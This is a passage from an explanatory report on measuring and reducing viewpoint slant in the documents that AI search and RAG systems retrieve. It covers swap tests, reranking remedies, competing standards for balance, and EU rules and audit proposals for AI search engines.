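Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. Suppose each rule produces one answer to each of 200 questions. The usual rule moves 50 answers one step towards "in favor" and 14 one step towards "against", and leaves the other 136 unchanged. The mean difference is 36/200 = 0.18, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.25, so the usual rule favors one side. With this much variation, a test needs about 230 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1.

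Results for questions on the same topic tend to be correlated, so an evaluator who asks five questions on each of 40 topics should average the differences within each topic and use a sample size of 40, not 200.

Running the usual rule twice shows how often answers change by chance. These changes have no consistent direction, so they widen the interval without shifting the mean. They matter more if the evaluator reports the share of answers that changed, because that share will be above zero even when the documents are identical.

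An agent's first search results affect its later queries, so changing those results also changes its later candidate pools. The evaluator can save the agent's state just before one search, give one copy the original results and another copy different results, and let both continue. The difference between the two runs includes everything that follows from that one selection.

### What to compare the usual rule with

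| Reference rule | What a difference means | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the pool | The ranking within the pool affects the answers | A slant in the pool as a whole |
| Second retriever, trained on other data | The answers depend on which retriever the operator chose | A slant that both retrievers share |
| Balanced set | The answers differ from those the model gives when each side has equal space | Whether equal space is the right standard |

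In the stance experiment, drawing documents at random from the top 20 left most of the slant in place, so most of it was already in those 20. Documents drawn at random tend to be less relevant, which can change answers for reasons unrelated to slant. Drawing only from documents with similar relevance scores reduces this problem.

The second retriever should reorder the same pool. To test the retriever that made the pool, the evaluator has to let each retriever search the whole corpus. The comparison then covers both selecting the pool and ordering it.

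In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues ran an experiment much like a swap test. For each question, their reranker gave the model either the most relevant liberal document or the most relevant conservative one, choosing between them with a set probability. The relationship between documents and answers was roughly linear, as in the experiments described earlier.

Refusals need a separate count because the documents can also affect whether a model takes a side. If a refusal scores zero, a model that switches from refusing every question to splitting its answers evenly between the two sides will appear unchanged.

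### Where a remedy can act

Remedies change different parts of the system. The numbers below come from different experiments and measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

| Where it acts | Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Draw positives and negatives from the same kind of text | Source bias shrank from −0.109 to −0.023 | Retrieval quality fell from 0.487 to 0.478 |
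| Embedder | Train it to lean the opposite way from the model | The average slant of six models' political answers reached about zero | Each model needs a different embedder |
| Reranker | Add randomness to the ranking | Patient groups appeared more in proportion to their numbers | Accuracy fell from 0.92 to about 0.88 with five documents |
| Final set | Set a quota for each side | The stance score fell from +0.373 to +0.153 | Needs a stance label for every document |
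| Prompt | Warn the model that one side may dominate | The stance score fell from +0.373 to +0.256 | Doesn't supply the missing arguments |
| Display | Warn people that the ranking is biased | The shift in voters' preferences fell from 39.0% to 22.1% | Depends on people correcting by the right amount |

A remedy can work only with the documents that earlier steps pass on. A quota can't add a document that is missing from the pool, and retraining the embedder can't retrieve one that is missing from the corpus. But changes to early steps have less predictable effects on the final answers, because the reranker and the language model still process the results. An operator can compare remedies by running a swap test on each.

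Where a ranker learns from people's reactions, designers could also penalize it for shifting their preferences, although researchers have tested this only in simulation.

### Matching the range of opinions in a corpus

Agrawal and colleagues want retrieval to treat questions of fact and questions of opinion differently. More evidence should narrow the possibilities to one answer when the question is factual, but give a better picture of how much people disagree when it is a matter of opinion.

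Two benchmarks suggest that ordinary retrievers do poorly at returning a balanced and complete set of perspectives. On one, about 58.5% of the results favored the supporting side. On the other, retrievers found every perspective in only 40% of cases.

They propose making the opinions in the retrieved documents resemble those of the relevant population, as estimated from the corpus. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution of opinions into the other. Work is the share of opinions moved multiplied by how far they move.

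Suppose half of the comments about a fee score −20 and half score +20 on the team's sentiment scale, which runs from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). If 80% of the retrieved comments score −20 and 20% score +20, then 30% of the retrieved comments would have to rise by 40 points to match the corpus. The distance is therefore 0.3 × 40 = 12.

The full objective adds up three quantities, and a system should make the total as small as possible:

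coverage + α × fidelity + β × fairness

Coverage is the distance between the population's opinions and those in the retrieved documents. Fidelity is the distance between the population's opinions and those a reader would infer from the answer. Fairness is the largest coverage gap for any demographic group. The weights are α and β. The distance used in the objective squares each move, so it penalizes large moves more heavily.

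Minimizing this total directly would take too much computation, so Agrawal and colleagues built a simpler system, O-RAG, that approximates only the coverage part. Before indexing, a language model splits each document by topic and labels each part with details such as the sentiment, its intensity and the type of author. A forum post that praises a shipping service and complains about fees would become two entries, one positive and one negative. The embedder then processes the labels along with the text.

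The team compared this index with an ordinary one on posts from an online sellers' forum and on reviews of three hotels. With 20 documents retrieved, it reduced the distance between the sentiment of the results and that of the corpus by 18% to 48%.

| Source | Distance, ordinary index | Distance, O-RAG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Silverton, Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
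| Ambassador, Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Ala Moana, Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

For the forum, the paper reports statistically significant reductions with 10, 40 and 60 documents, but not with the 20 used in the table.

Five annotators also compared answers to 48 questions about the forum without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred the O-RAG answers 79.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%). The annotators were colleagues of the researchers, and the test didn't measure whether readers accurately understood how opinion was divided.

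Part of the improvement probably comes from finding more relevant text. Of the documents retrieved from the ordinary forum index, 24.8% mentioned the topic of the question, compared with 35.4% from O-RAG. In one comparison, splitting documents by topic without adding opinion labels produced a wider spread of sentiment than the full system did. The researchers also chose topics on which opinions differed, so the gains may be smaller on typical questions.

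### Diversity ranking

Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, is a much older way to vary the results. Carbonell and Goldstein proposed it in 1998. It picks documents one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

λ × sim(query, document) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any document already picked)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary ranking by relevance. Lower values penalize repetition more.

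In the earlier example about school hours, the study on sleep ranked first, and the attendance report beat the report on bus costs by 0.92 to 0.90. The inner product of the sleep study's vector with the attendance report's is 0.87, and with the bus report's it is 0.82. With λ = 0.5, the scores for second place are:

- Attendance report: 0.5 × 0.92 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.025
- Bus report: 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.040

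The model now reads about sleep and bus costs. MMR added the opposing document because its vector differed more from the first document's. The method used no information about which side either document took.

This won't always work because, as Agrawal and colleagues point out, two documents with opposing views on the same topic may use much the same words and so have similar vectors. If one report concludes that later starts raise bus costs and another concludes that they don't, MMR may treat the second as a repeat and leave it out. In the stance experiment, a method of this kind removed only about half of the slant.

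### Randomized and fair reranking

A ranker that always selects the five highest-scoring documents leaves out the sixth every time, however small the difference in score. Randomized ranking gives lower-scoring documents a chance of selection. Usually, a document's chance of being drawn first is proportional to e^(α × score). If two documents score 1.0 and 0.5, the first is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn first when α = 1 and 55 times as likely when α = 8.

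*Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) measured how random ranking affects accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B read a hospital discharge summary and a list of procedures that similar patients had undergone, then chose the patient's main procedure from four options. The researchers tested 4,485 summaries and repeated each random ranking 100 times.

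| How the system picked similar patients | Accuracy with 5 patients | Accuracy with 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No similar patients | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Highest scores | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mild randomness (α = 8) | about 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Strong randomness (α = 1) | about 0.79 | 0.73 |

Mild randomness lowered performance by about four percentage points with five retrieved patients and one point with 100. With strong randomness, the model did slightly worse than it did with no similar patients at all.

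In return, randomness made the retrieved patients better reflect the mix of gender, ethnicity, religion and insurance in the records. But in this task, there was almost no gap in accuracy between groups for it to close. With ordinary ranking, the differences were at most 0.01 and generally not statistically significant.

Random selection will also leave some users with a one-sided set of texts, even if the pool is evenly divided and the sides average out over thousands of answers.

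*Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses fair reranking to control the mix of documents within each set. It ranks them so that the top documents stay close to a target mix, however many are taken. With a target of half and half, the first two documents would include one from each group, and the first four would include two from each. The method then estimates the remaining imbalance and makes small corrections to the model's output, mostly where the model's decision is close. When classifying people's occupations, it reduced the imbalance more than the alternatives tested while "largely preserving utility".

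ReFaRAG is also a fair reranker and leaves the embedder unchanged. But the document it picks may be less relevant than the one from the other side, especially when one side has written little on the question. Someone has to set the target mix for both methods.

### What counts as balanced

Suppose a parent asks an AI search engine whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link. In this invented example, 600 of the 1,000 relevant passages in the search engine's corpus assert a link, because people who believe in one post about it often. The corpus also contains 20 studies, 18 of which found no link. The search engine can show ten passages.

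The last column of the table is for a naive reader who starts with even odds and multiplies or divides them by 1.5 for each passage, as in the earlier 20-document example.

| Target | Passages asserting a link | Passages denying one | Reader's probability of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sides | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| The corpus's own mix | 6 | 4 | 0.69 |
| The balance of the studies | 1 | 9 | 0.04 |
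| The user's wishes, if the parent wants stories of vaccine injury | 10 | 0 | 0.98 |

Giving both sides equal space would make a settled question look open, and matching the corpus's proportions would make the false claim look probable. An operator who ran a swap test against a balanced set could find a large difference in this case and mistakenly adjust a system that was working well.

Giving each side equal space still has advantages. An auditor can check it by counting, and the operator doesn't have to judge who is right. But somebody has to decide what the sides are. If the system splits one of two sides into moderate and strong versions and gives all three positions equal space, that side gets two-thirds of the total.

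Agrawal and colleagues defend representing views in proportion to their prevalence, partly because this wouldn't give fringe views the same space as common ones. They also argue that filtering out fringe views would hide the bias, since users can't see what is missing. They acknowledge that the corpus may be a biased sample of the population. One person can post a hundred times, and many news outlets block AI crawlers while others don't. Where a representative survey exists, it would be a better guide to what people think.

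Expert evidence is the best target for the parent's question, but a stance label is a crude way to apply it. The vaccine can cause fever and, rarely, seizures, and a filter that removed "anti-vaccine" passages might remove accurate information about these side effects. Somebody also has to decide which experts count, which is harder on a new subject with few studies.

Following the user's wishes respects people's right to choose what they read. But a query may not reflect well what someone would want to see, since Leung and Urminsky found that people can search one-sidedly without meaning to.

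The right target depends on the question. If the parent asks whether the vaccine causes autism, the answer should rely on the studies. If the parent asks why some families refuse it, the answer should describe those families' reasons, including mistaken ones. Whether schools should require it depends partly on values, so the system should include the main arguments on each side and check their factual claims against the evidence.

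A system that changes its target in this way has to identify the type of each question, and it will make mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues note that even a search for shipping rates can return complaints about price increases alongside the official price list. If the operator publishes the target for each type of question, outsiders can at least tell whether a result reflects a mistake or the operator's policy.

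### What EU law requires of AI search

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use to suggest information, and why some matter more than others. Article 27 doesn't apply to search engines, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), even though the requirement seems to suit AI search. The official text from the Council of the EU defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, and search engines are a separate category. Even platforms don't have to publish every criterion or the exact weights.

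Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have other duties. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, so as of early December 2026 they don't yet bind it.

| Duty of very large search engines | How it could apply to the selection of text |
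|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks at least once a year | The risks include harm to media pluralism, civic discourse and elections, and the assessment must consider algorithmic systems |
| Reduce the risks found | Measures may include testing and adapting algorithms |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Auditors check whether the measures are adequate |
| Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Regulators may ask how an algorithm works and how the company tested it |
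| Offer an option without profiling | Users could avoid rankings based on their personal data |

The legal basis for applying the last duty to search engines is awkward, because the Act's definition of a recommender system mentions only online platforms. But Freshfields and a European Parliament summary both say that very large search engines must offer the option. The option could matter for chatbots that remember their users, since Hagar found that a one-line memory can change which publishers a model cites.

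*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. ChatGPT search has a reported 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is unsettled whether the Act's duties extend to conversations without search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think they could, because the Act covers a search engine's "related systems".

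Google already has these duties for its search engine. It submitted a special risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. In October 2025, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch used the new data access rules to investigate the feature. It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search, which bears more on publishers' traffic than on Google's choice of sources.

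A second law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts how the largest technology companies treat their competitors. In July 2026, the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search illegally ranked services belonging to its parent company, Alphabet, above rival ones. The fine was €460 million, and the finding didn't cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. Publishers are trying to change that through a separate EU investigation, which could lead to fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. Five French publisher groups submitted evidence about AI Overviews to it in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

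These rules cover risks, access to data and favoritism towards a company's own services. They don't specify what mix of views an AI search engine should retrieve, so the company chooses the mix, subject to the findings of its risk assessment and auditors.

### Proposals for disclosure and outside audit

Aral and colleagues want governments to require audited "Answer Engine Transparency" reports from dominant AI search companies. The reports would include how often AI answers a query, how often people click on its sources, what types of website it cites and how many of its claims lack support. The researchers also propose public funding for independent panels that would repeat the same measurements over time, much as statisticians track prices with a fixed basket of goods.

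Other proposals would change what users see. Companies could link each claim to a specific passage, mark claims on which reputable sources disagree, and set diversity quotas for reliable sources. On subjects such as public health, regulators could require a minimum number of varied links near the top of the answer. Marking a contested claim shows readers a disagreement that a smooth summary might hide, but only if the system has retrieved both sides.

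Reports on citations would make outside audits easier to compare, but they wouldn't reveal which documents the system considered and left out. For a swap test, an auditor needs the candidate pool, the scores, the final set and a way to run the model on a different set. Companies could log the pool, scores and final set for a random sample of queries and let auditors rerun the model under supervision.

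Approved researchers may be able to get this data under the Digital Services Act, which lets them request non-public information to study systemic risks. Freshfields expects disputes over trade secrets, security and privacy. A supervised test would reveal less than publishing the ranking formula, because the auditor could report how the answers differed without disclosing how the ranker works.
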